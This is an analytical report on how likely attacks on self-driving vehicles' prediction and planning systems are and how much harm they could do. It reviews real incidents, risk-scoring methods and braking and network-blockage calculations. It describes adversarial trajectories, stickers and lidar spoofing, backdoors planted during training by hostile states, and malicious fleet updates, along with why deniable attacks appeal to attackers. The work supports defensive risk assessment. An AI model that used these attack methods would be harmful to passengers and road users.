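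The method also works on human drivers. On 1 September 2022, attackers placed bulk orders through the Russian ride-hailing app Yandex Taxi, which sent several dozen drivers to one area of Moscow. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* reports a standstill of about 40 minutes on part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road, while Security Affairs (2022) reports more than two hours. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility and said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine.

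According to the National Law Review, Yandex did not confirm who was behind the attack, but said it had added software to detect such orders and would compensate the drivers. This is the only one of these cases with an apparent link to a war.

### Break-ins by researchers

The most serious demonstrations of control over real cars came from security researchers. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely manipulated the steering, brakes and transmission of an unmodified production car without touching it first. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

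The NIS Cooperation Group lists several later intrusions. In 2016, researchers took remote control of a Tesla's driving functions through the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands between a car's components. In 2023, another team reached the same kind of network through a Tesla Model 3's Bluetooth connection. In 2024, a researcher needed only a car's number plate to find its location, unlock its doors and start its engine through the manufacturer's online systems.

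These intruders did not need to fool a predictor, but their work matters here because it shows that one flaw can affect many vehicles. The flaw that Miller and Valasek exploited led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, whereas a cone stops one vehicle until somebody removes it. As far as anyone has recorded, criminals have attacked other targets. The group reports real attacks that disabled charging stations, and the real incidents it found in manufacturers' cloud systems mainly involved stolen or accidentally lost data.

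### What the record can miss

Most of these cases are known because somebody wanted attention or a frightened passenger spoke up. Carr and Safe Street Rebel published videos, and Walz wrote about his prank three months later. He assumed that, at the time, it looked to Waymo much like the end of a big concert. We are less likely to hear about an attack by someone who wanted to cause a crash and avoid prison, because that person would not post about it.

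Official records also omit some incidents. Waymo authorised its investigators to report only seven of the roughly 30 incidents in Denver to the police, and none had led to a prosecution at that point.

An attack that misleads a vehicle's prediction would be much harder to notice than a thrown egg. If a driver deliberately drifts toward a robotaxi's lane and the robotaxi brakes without being hit, there may be no report. If a van then runs into the back of the robotaxi, the crash report will describe a sudden stop and a van that was following too closely. When the form has no field for intent, nobody has a reason to ask about the car that drifted, which touched neither vehicle and has probably left. Griffith mentions a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a result that Waymo disputes. Even if the study is right, an overall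 rate can't show whether anyone provoked some of the braking.

The company's own logs are better evidence, but they also record a lot of drifting that isn't malicious. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week. If ordinary traffic caused one needless slowdown every 1,000 miles (a made-up rate, for illustration), there would be 4,000 a week, and ten deliberate ones would be hard to pick out.

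If someone attacks a robotaxi through the way they drive, its cameras may well record their number plate, so identifying the car is easier than proving intent. A backdoor's hidden trigger is strong evidence of intent, but it may give no clue to who put it there.

Repeated incidents involving the same car could help show whether they were deliberate. A company could search its logs for predicted lane changes that never happened and check whether the same number plate keeps appearing. Some repeated plates would belong to commuters who drive badly on the same road every morning, but a plate that appeared ten times in different parts of a city would be worth investigating.

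## How likely is a deliberate attack on prediction or planning?

The likelihood depends on the type of attack. People will almost certainly keep blocking robotaxis, and some drivers will probably pretend to cut in so that a robotaxi lets them through. Someone is much less likely to calculate a misleading path and drive it to cause a crash, but nobody has a good way to estimate that probability. An estimate can start from the record so far, the effort an attack takes, expert opinion, or possible motives, but all four are weak evidence, for different reasons.

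### Zero known attacks in 200 million miles

Suppose that attacks happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is the one for which

e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Waymo has driven about 200 million miles with no publicly documented attack on its prediction or planning software. When no events have been observed in n miles, statisticians use 3 ÷ n as a 95% upper bound on the rate, which they call the rule of three. For Waymo, that bound is 3 ÷ 200 million, or about one attack every 67 million miles.

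Waymo now drives 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. At that mileage, its clean record is still compatible with about three attacks a year.

The bound also assumes that somebody noticed every attack. If only a fraction d of attacks become known, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (d × n). A driver who makes a robotaxi brake needlessly may never be reported. If one such attack in a hundred became known, the bound would be 1.5 per million miles, or six a week. For attacks that seriously injure someone, d should be much higher, because a serious crash leads to an investigation even if nobody suspects intent. The record is therefore decent evidence that attacks causing serious injuries have been rare so far, but almost no evidence of how common harmless attacks are.

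The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A bound calculated in June 2023 for traffic cones on bonnets would have been no use for predicting the rate in July, when activists published a video and encouraged people to copy it.

Attacks aren't independent either. Police linked one man in Denver to about 30 of them. If a few persistent people are responsible for most attacks, the attack rate depends mainly on how many such people live where robotaxis drive, and counting miles is a poor way to estimate that.

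### Scoring the attacker's effort

Attackers will usually prefer methods that are cheap, easy and hard to notice. Chakraborty and Chen (2024) scored attacks on this basis in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. They reviewed 56 papers on physical attacks against perception, published from 2017 to 2023, and sorted the attacks into eight types. One laser attack had a high success rate in experiments, but Chakraborty and Chen doubt that many people would use it because the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

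They call their score "daily-life risk" and define it as the likelihood that someone will use a given attack in real life, so it leaves out severity. The formula is

Risk(A) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × … × P(A | Rₙ)

A is the attack, each R is one of its properties, and each P is the likelihood that an attacker will use A given that property. Chakraborty and Chen list seven properties: the knowledge the attacker needs, the success rate, how well the attack works in different weather and lighting, how easy it is to deploy, how stealthy it is, what it costs, and whether researchers tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle.

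They score only deployability, stealth and cost. A high rating for deployability or stealth counts as 1, a medium one as 2/3 and a low one as 1/3. The values are reversed for cost because attackers prefer cheap methods.

| Attack on perception | Deployability | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a photo of a pedestrian | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Patterned sticker or poster on an object | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
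| Camouflage covering a whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

The researchers estimated the values themselves. They say real values would require a user study, and they plan to add the other four properties later.

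Despite the notation, the scores aren't probabilities. A probability of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use a printed image, but the formula doesn't specify where or within what period. The lowest possible score is 1/27, or about 0.04, so no attack can score more than 27 times as high as another, although the real difference in likelihood could be a factor of thousands.

Multiplying the values also assumes that the properties are independent, but expensive equipment is often bulky and conspicuous too, so the laser is penalized three times for much the same reason. The score doesn't measure whether an attack works, so the printed image ranks first even though a vehicle with lidar can detect that it is flat.

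Still, the order looks roughly right. The stop sign on Jason Carr's T-shirt was more or less a printed image, and there are no known laser attacks on robotaxis in traffic.

Chakraborty and Chen didn't score attacks on prediction, but their arithmetic can illustrate what the likelihood of an adversarial trajectory depends on. Its stealth is high, because a drifting car looks like ordinary traffic. (The robotaxi's cameras may record the number plate, but this rating is about whether anyone notices the attack.) Its deployability is perhaps medium, because the attacker has to find a robotaxi in the right situation. If the path is so precise that a computer has to steer the attacker's car, the cost is high:

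2/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.22

If an ordinary driver in an ordinary car can do it, the cost is low:

2/3 × 1 × 1 = 0.67

The higher score ties with the patterned sticker for second place, while the lower one falls between specially shaped objects and electromagnetic interference. The two scores differ only because of whether a person can drive the path. A person could probably make a shift like the half-metre one that caused hard braking in a scene by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, but not the seven-centimetre adjustments that Schumann and colleagues calculated.

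Placing cardboard boxes by the road to make a planner stop would score 1, the same as the printed image, because cardboard is cheap, is easy to put down and looks like litter.

### What the EU's experts concluded

The NIS Cooperation Group based the ratings in its 2026 assessment on expert judgement. Experts from the member states listed the 107 risks they considered most relevant. They then assigned each risk an impact category and a likelihood category and gave their reasons. The group's delegates afterwards discussed the results in a workshop and in long follow-up talks.

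Fourteen risks received a "critical" impact rating and a "medium" likelihood rating, the highest combination any risk received. The group made this its threshold for a top risk because it considered such risks too likely to dismiss and thought they might require countries to act together.

Three of the 14 concern the systems that process sensor data and make driving decisions. In one, an attacker uses "adversarial techniques" to change how an ADS or driver assistance works. In another, a hostile state tampers with the system during training so that it misbehaves in certain situations abroad, or on command. In the third, an attacker who has broken into another part of the vehicle moves into the driving software.

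The experts evidently consider such attacks plausible, even though they found no recorded attack on a vehicle's onboard AI. But it's hard to turn "medium" into a probability, because the group's method is an internal document and outsiders can't check whether the word means once a year or once in a century. The category must be broad, since the group also gives a medium rating to sabotage by a coerced supplier, which it describes as a "black swan" and "not highly likely".

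The rating for adversarial techniques is even less informative about prediction. In support, the group cites demonstrations of stickers on road signs, phantom images and lidar spoofing, all of which corrupt what the vehicle perceives. The assessment gives no way to tell whether the drifting car is more or less likely than these attacks.

The experts who rated the risks had also proposed them, and people may find a scenario more plausible once they have imagined it in detail. The assessment also has a policy purpose, since it accompanies the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which was published two weeks after the assessment was finished and recommends ways for member states to depend less on high-risk suppliers. This is a reason to check the ratings against other evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

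Experts also have a poor record at this kind of forecast. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) cites research on expert predictions of what other nations, combatants and political leaders would do. The experts' probabilities tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

### A supplier under pressure

The EU experts' argument is strongest for attacks through suppliers, because a manufacturer already has access to its vehicles. In two of the 14 top risks, a hostile state gains physical control of a fleet by forcing a carmaker or a major parts supplier to hide malicious hardware or software in its products. In another, an attacker delivers malicious code through an ordinary over-the-air update.

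The NIS Cooperation Group gives real examples of manufacturers' remote access to vehicles. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled vehicles that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function in its buses that let the manufacturer stop them remotely. Manufacturers check the content of their own updates, so existing safeguards may not catch a malicious update that the manufacturer sends.

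These examples show that a manufacturer could carry out such an attack, but the group thinks that the fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation deters most companies. That deterrent is weaker if the company's government orders the attack. The likelihood then depends mostly on relations between states. It could be close to zero for twenty years and high in the week before a war, so an average annual rate would be misleading.

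It's less clear that a state with this access would attack prediction or planning. If it can push an update to every vehicle, it can make them all stop. A backdoor in the planner would be useful mainly to a state that wanted the crashes to look like software faults. As the group warned, such an attack would be hard to prove.

### Would an attacker bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask a similar question about stop signs. By then, dozens of papers had proposed defences against tiny changes that make a model misread an image, and many justified the work as security research. A common example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash.

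Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could just knock the sign over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not fool the vehicle's model. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of a different sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

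The researchers looked for a real system that someone would want to attack and could attack only by making a change no human could notice. They couldn't find a compelling case. They also mention that self-driving cars must handle pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them anyway. Six years later, Carr wore such a shirt for a video.

Their argument is about images, but it also works for prediction and planning if one starts from what the attacker wants.

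| What the person wants | Simplest way to get it | What a calculated attack on prediction or planning adds |
|---|---|---|
| A funny video | Stand in front of the vehicle | Almost nothing |
| A protest that people notice | Put a cone on the bonnet | Almost nothing, since a subtle attack gets no attention |
| To get ahead of a robotaxi in traffic | Pretend to cut in | A more reliable trick, but far more work |
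| To hurt a passenger | Attack the passenger or ram the car | A chance that it looks like an accident |
| To stop many vehicles at once | Misuse the update or dispatch system | A chance that it looks like a software fault |

Unlike the others, the driver who wants to get ahead has no simpler method than misleading the prediction. It needs no equipment or preparation, the reward is immediate, and the driver can do it again the next morning. This will probably be the most common way people deliberately exploit prediction, though most of them wouldn't think of it as an attack.

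An attacker may still prefer a subtle attack to simpler means because, as Gilmer and colleagues concede, it may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. A driver who drifts half a metre within their own lane can say they were tired, whereas ramming a robotaxi is obviously a crime. A knocked-over sign is soon repaired, but drifting leaves nothing to repair, so the attacker can repeat it until the company finds the pattern in its logs.

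Attackers may also choose these attacks over simpler sabotage because they can affect more vehicles, which is the strongest reason for organised attackers. Someone has to knock signs over one at a time, but a backdoor can affect every vehicle that receives the altered model. One person can also work out a misleading path and post a version that others can drive.

These advantages matter only to the few people who want deniability, are willing to hurt strangers, and have the patience to learn how a particular robotaxi reacts. Most people who have interfered with robotaxis so far wanted an audience or were angry, and a covert attack would have been no use to them.

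### Opponents who react

An estimate of likelihood can also change what attackers do. US counter-terrorism planners have used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Its factors correspond to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the factors are subjective and that the formula ignores correlations between them. He also argues that analysts err when they assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how the opponent pursues its goals and adapts.

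The sign attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars illustrate the correlation. If 30 attackers each picked one at random, about two would succeed, but if they could all test in private first, almost all would. The formula is still correct if the analyst uses the success rate of real attackers rather than the laboratory rate, because people who know that their attack will fail tend not to try it.

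Brown and Cox show how publishing an estimate of which attacks are likely can make the estimate wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the list might skip the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attack in the middle then becomes the most likely. Another attacker, unsure which attack would succeed, might treat the same list as advice and choose the one at the top. However good the experts are, the accuracy of their ranking depends on how the attacker responds to it.

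Another of their examples shows that keeping the list secret doesn't fully solve the problem. An attacker can choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. On a simple analysis, the defender should defend only against B, since it looks better for the attacker.

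But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then

defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Spreading the defence is better, although the original odds haven't changed. An attacker who buys a car and tests it in private is doing this kind of research.

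Past success rates can mislead too. In a third example, attack B worked better than attack A for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. But skilled attackers had mostly chosen A and unskilled ones B, so the overall success rates were 46% for A and only 11% for B, which made A look like the bigger problem. A defender who strengthened protection against A would push both groups toward the attack that works better for them. Robotaxi companies could make the same mistake if they judged an attack by pranksters' results with it.

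Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best outcome. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might plausibly know. For a robotaxi company, this favours measures that help against many attacks over a patch for whichever attack looks most likely this year. One such measure is keeping a safe distance behind the robotaxi when it brakes, but the company can't make the driver behind keep that distance, so it would also have to limit how hard its vehicles brake for uncertain forecasts.

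They also suggest that well-informed attackers may be less likely to attack. In their example with A and B, an attacker who can research both options sometimes finds that neither works and gives up, which reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. A company might therefore deter some attackers by publishing convincing tests showing that a half-metre drift barely slows its vehicles, though publishing a list of unfixed weaknesses would encourage attacks.

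This critique has limits. Brown and Cox's examples are invented and use simple numbers chosen to prove a point, and a company with a fixed budget still has to decide which weakness to fix first. The 2010 defence of the formula by Ezell and colleagues, which Brown and Cox criticise, calls expected harm a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. The critique also assumes an opponent who studies the defences. A rate from past incidents isn't good enough for an organised group or a state, but it may be for people who don't study the defences, such as a teenager in a stop-sign T-shirt, at least until somebody posts a new trick.

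### Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

An attack becomes more likely if it takes less skill and money. A manager at QNX, the main expert in Hong's article about the 50 Waymos, says that AI tools are lowering the cost of attacks on vehicles. QNX benefits if carmakers worry about security, so his claim needs independent support.

The best published experimental support for the manager's claim comes from Burbano and colleagues, who found that false signs worked better with phrases proposed by a language model than with random ones. An ordinary chatbot can therefore help an attacker, although the attacker still needs a way to test the signs on the vehicle's model or a similar one. The support is only indirect, because Burbano and colleagues didn't measure how much time or money the language model saved.

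AI tools should help attackers calculate an adversarial trajectory. The researchers who developed these attacks had to write search programs and simulate how a car moves, and a coding assistant can now do much of that work for someone with less training. It can't provide access to the company's predictor, a car that follows the path, or the willingness to drive it beside a vehicle full of cameras. If AI reduced the cost rating in the illustration above from high to medium, the score would double from 0.22 to 0.44, but if the cost is mainly the computer-controlled car, the score wouldn't change.

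AI helps least with the cheapest attacks, because a cardboard box or a traffic cone already costs almost nothing and anyone can copy the idea from a video. AI could help someone search a planner's code for safety margins that are too wide, but only the developers of a commercial robotaxi have its code.

AI might help an attacker design a backdoor that is harder to find, but an insider or a coerced supplier would still have to put it in.

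AI probably helps attackers most with breaking into the vehicle's software or the company's servers, because they can do nearly all of that work at a computer, without being near the vehicle. An intruder who gets in this way doesn't need to mislead the vehicle's prediction, so cheaper AI tools could make attacks on automated vehicles more common while making attacks on prediction a smaller share of them.

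## How much harm could a successful attack do?

A successful attack can cause a delay of a few seconds or keep ambulances out of half a city. The harm depends mostly on the traffic around the vehicle and on how many vehicles the attack affects at once.

### Needless braking, worked through

Suppose an ADS and a car behind it are both driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one second apart, so the gap is 30 metres. A false forecast makes the ADS brake at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard.

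In those 1.5 seconds, the ADS slows by 8 × 1.5 = 12 m/s, and the gap shrinks by ½ × 8 × 1.5² = 9 metres, to 21 metres. From then on, both cars slow down at the same rate, so the car behind closes the remaining 21 metres at 12 m/s, which takes another 1.75 seconds. The cars collide 3.25 seconds after the braking began, with the ADS at 4 m/s and the car behind at 16 m/s.

How badly people are hurt depends mainly on how much the collision changes their car's speed, which crash investigators call delta-v. If the two cars weigh the same and don't bounce apart, both end up at 10 m/s, a change of 6 m/s (22 km/h) for each. Rear-end collisions of that size often cause neck injuries but rarely kill anyone wearing a seat belt. If the vehicle behind is a lorry 20 times as heavy, the lorry barely slows and the car in front speeds up by about 11 m/s (41 km/h), which makes serious injury much more likely.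 A motorcyclist behind the ADS would be in even more danger.

The same calculation for other conditions gives these results:

| Speed of both cars | Gap | Reaction time of the driver behind | Braking of the ADS | Closing speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 2.5 s | 8 m/s² | 20 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s |
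| Either speed | More than 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | No contact |
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | No contact |

At a city speed of 10 m/s, the closing speed falls only from 12 to 9 m/s, because the ADS has already stopped before the driver behind touches the brake. A longer gap helps much more. If both cars can brake equally hard, they don't collide at any speed as long as the gap in seconds is longer than the driver's reaction time. If a distracted driver takes one second longer to react, the closing speed rises from 12 to 20 m/s.

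The last row assumes that the driver behind can still brake at 8 m/s². It is the most useful row for engineers, because the ADS's own braking is the only factor in the table that the ADS controls. How long the ADS brakes also matters. If the next forecasts are correct and it brakes for only half a second, the gap has shrunk by only five metres by the time the driver behind reacts.

The motorway case now applies to fewer robotaxis. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Cars with driver assistance still use these roads, though their drivers can override needless braking.

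### Missing a real danger

When an ADS brakes for no reason, the driver behind can still prevent a crash, but often nobody else can if an attack hides a real danger from the ADS.

Suppose an ADS driving at 12 m/s (43 km/h) would normally notice a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², it stops in nine metres. If an attack delays recognition until the pedestrian is five metres away, the vehicle hits them at 8 m/s (29 km/h), or at 12 m/s if it never recognises them. Most pedestrians survive an impact at about 30 km/h, but the risk of death rises steeply at higher speeds.

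A swerve into oncoming traffic is worse for the people inside. If two cars of equal mass meet head-on at 20 m/s each, the speed of each changes by 20 m/s, over three times as much as in the motorway example. The energy the cars absorb grows with the square of this change, so it is about 11 times as high. Such crashes are often fatal even with seat belts and airbags.

These outcomes are harder to bring about than needless braking. An onboard collision check like Waymo's should reject a path into a vehicle it can detect, and in the experiment with hidden left turns the attacker had to crash their own car. The attacks that can kill most directly therefore tend to be the hardest to carry out. Easier attacks mostly waste time, though they can be dangerous when a lorry is close behind the vehicle.

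### One blocked street

If a vehicle stops and stays there, most of the harm is delay. If nobody can get round it, a 20-minute blockage on a single-lane street that carries 600 vehicles an hour delays about 200 vehicles by an average of ten minutes each, or 33 vehicle-hours in total. This is an annoyance for most road users, but it could do serious harm if one of the delayed vehicles is an ambulance.

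Automated vehicles have accidentally obstructed emergency services several times. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that evening, including about a car in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting on 1 March 2026.

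A human driver blocking the way usually moves within seconds of hearing a siren or seeing a police officer wave. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides from the City & County of San Francisco's transport and emergency departments, argues that eye contact, gestures and conversation work much faster than AV companies' hotlines and remote advisers. In city records, unexpected stops by Cruise vehicles lasted from minutes to hours.

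A long stop can also drain a vehicle's battery, after which no remote instruction can move it. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of charge and then blocked traffic for hours. An attacker who held a vehicle in place for long enough could cause the same problem.

All of these failures were accidental. An attacker could stop a car with a traffic cone and choose the street and time so that it blocks an ambulance, which an accidental failure would do only by chance.

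### When many vehicles stop together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per hour, and a tow truck deals with it. Suppose instead that a single cause stalls the entire fleet, also with a 1-in-1,000 chance per hour. The average number of stalls is the same, but all 1,000 cars stall at once, about every six weeks. This is a correlated failure, and it does more harm than 1,000 separate stalls because it uses up the tow trucks, remote staff and alternative routes all at the same time.

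San Francisco's power cut came close to a natural experiment on this. It affected about a third of the city and switched off the traffic lights there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for a response.

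KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That might be enough on an ordinary day, but if 800 requests arrived at once, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes, assuming all 70 operators were free and each request took a minute.

Reports differ on how many robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. SFCTA and KQED both write that more than 1,500 did, but Waymo had only a little over 800 in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The higher figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stalled more than once. Crews had to move more than 60 cars by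 hand.

The emergency hotline was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo has since changed its software to handle dark traffic signals more decisively. It also says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, but at the city's hearing in March its representatives wouldn't say how many people it had added.

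During the power cut, the vehicles' data connection still worked well enough for remote staff to give at least some help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculates about a power cut that also takes down wireless communications, which would leave robotaxis with no remote help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a similar concern in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). He wants regulators to demand proof that the vehicles can cope with an earthquake.

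Something like this happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, without a power cut. At about 9 p.m., robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu began stopping in the road. Police counted more than 100 stopped vehicles and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road while traffic passed on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported waits of nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

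The most detailed explanation comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, an article in the Chinese technology column 数智研究社 (2026), which gives no source for it. The article claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as their safety response was designed to make them do. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this explanation is right, an intruder who could cut that connection could stop the cars without access to the driving software.

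It is hard to tell what share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet failed, because the Los Angeles Times puts the fleet in the hundreds, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it above 1,000. The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring, because it was late evening and the drivers behind evidently had enough room in most cases. A simultaneous stop in dense, fast traffic would repeat the braking example a hundred times, with some drivers following less than 1.5 seconds behind.

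### How many stopped cars it takes to block a city

Physicists have estimated where local blockages turn into a blocked city. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated an attack that disables many internet-connected cars at once and leaves them where they happen to be. A road is blocked when disabled cars stand so close together across all its lanes that nobody can weave between them. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and n disabled cars in each lane, the formula is

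q = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L)

chance of a blocked road = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

Here s is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic, and q is the chance that two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for another car to pass between them.

Suppose a two-lane road one kilometre long has six disabled cars in each lane. The chance q that a given pair of cars, one from each lane, blocks the road is about 0.028. There are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one of them blocks the road is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%. Six cars per kilometre of lane is less than 5% of bumper-to-bumper traffic. With three lanes and the same density in each, the chance falls to about 15%, because three cars have to line up.

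Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated traffic and against recorded positions of real cars, and it matched both closely. They then applied it to every street in Manhattan:

| Disabled cars | Effect on Manhattan |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 in total | More than 95% of street connections remain, but a neighbourhood can be cut off |
| About 13 per kilometre of lane | The street network breaks into separate pieces |
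| More than about 20 per kilometre of lane | Almost every road is blocked |

In one run with 2,500 disabled cars, more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park were blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations drops sharply at 13 disabled cars per kilometre, which is about 30% of the cars on the road in medium traffic.

No robotaxi fleet comes near that. Waymo had about 3,000 cars across the whole country in March 2026, and even if all of them had been in Manhattan, the network would probably have stayed connected. An attack on private cars could do more harm. The four largest manufacturers each accounted for about 10% of the cars registered in New York State, and Vivek and colleagues calculate that disabling one manufacturer's cars during rush hour would break up the network with a probability above 40%, rising to above 95% for two manufacturers. These figures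 assume that the attack disables every car from the targeted manufacturers. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) cites an estimate that only about 20% of US vehicles could connect to the internet in 2020, though the share was growing.

The thresholds may also be too high for attacks on planning. Vivek and colleagues ignore intersections, because cars that stop at random rarely stop in one. In San Francisco, the robotaxis stopped at intersections because the traffic signals there had gone dark, and a car in the middle of an intersection can block two streets. A few hundred cars were enough to delay fire crews. On the other hand, the model leaves every disabled car in place, while people would start pushing and towing them away.

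As a remedy, the researchers suggest splitting the cars' communications into separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected cars, an intrusion into one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

### Which attacks can reach a fleet

A correlated failure needs a weakness that many vehicles share and a trigger that reaches them at the same time. Attacks staged on or beside the road usually lack the shared trigger. Every robotaxi from one company may misjudge a drifting car in the same way, but someone has to drive that way beside each of them. Boxes placed by the road affect only the vehicles that pass them. Posting the method online could lead to many incidents in a month, but it is very unlikely to cause a hundred in the same minute.

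A backdoor can stop a whole fleet at once only if something, such as a set time of day, triggers it in every vehicle together. A malicious update can carry both the weakness and the trigger, because it can program every vehicle to stop at a set time. An attack through a supplier whose parts or software go into several brands could reach further than one through any single manufacturer.

The power cut suggests an attack route between these two. It changed the surroundings of many cars at once, without anyone altering the cars or standing near them, and the cars all needed the same few remote workers. Disrupting anything that many vehicles depend on can have this effect, including map data, satellite positioning, the mobile network and the dispatch system that Riley Walz's 50 false orders exploited. A company can therefore lose the use of its fleet for an evening even if its planner is well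 defended.

### Six imagined attacks

A Norwegian study by Sunniva Meyer, Rune Elvik and Espen Johnsson tried to cover this whole range with invented scenarios. Connected Automated Driving summarises the study in *Risk analysis for forecasting cyberattacks against connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021).

| Scenario | Attacker | What happens | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyriding | Three teenagers | They take over an uncle's car and make it speed | A child dies |
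| Kidnapping | Organised criminals | They redirect a car carrying a billionaire's child | Trauma and a ransom |
| Domestic abuse | A rejected lover | He or she locks the victim in and reroutes the car for about an hour | Trauma |
| Autopilot manipulation | Environmental protesters | Dummies beside the road mislead vehicles about where the lane goes | Many minor injuries, some serious |
| Large accident | A state-backed group | It corrupts sensors near an icy roundabout | Ten vehicles crash and several people die |
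| Paralysis | A state | A hostile update stops every car of one brand at 4 p.m. | Crashes nationwide, blocked streets, delayed rescues |

Only the protesters attack entirely from the roadside. Their attack takes little technical knowledge, but it injures more people than the joyride, the kidnapping or the domestic abuse because they repeat it in many towns on the same day. In the paralysis scenario, the brand accounts for 23% of the country's cars, more than twice the share of any manufacturer in the Manhattan calculation.

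The researchers followed a Norwegian standard for cases in which nobody can calculate probabilities, so the scenarios can't be used to judge which attack is likely. They also chose the outcomes themselves, and could just as easily have had the joyride end in minor damage.

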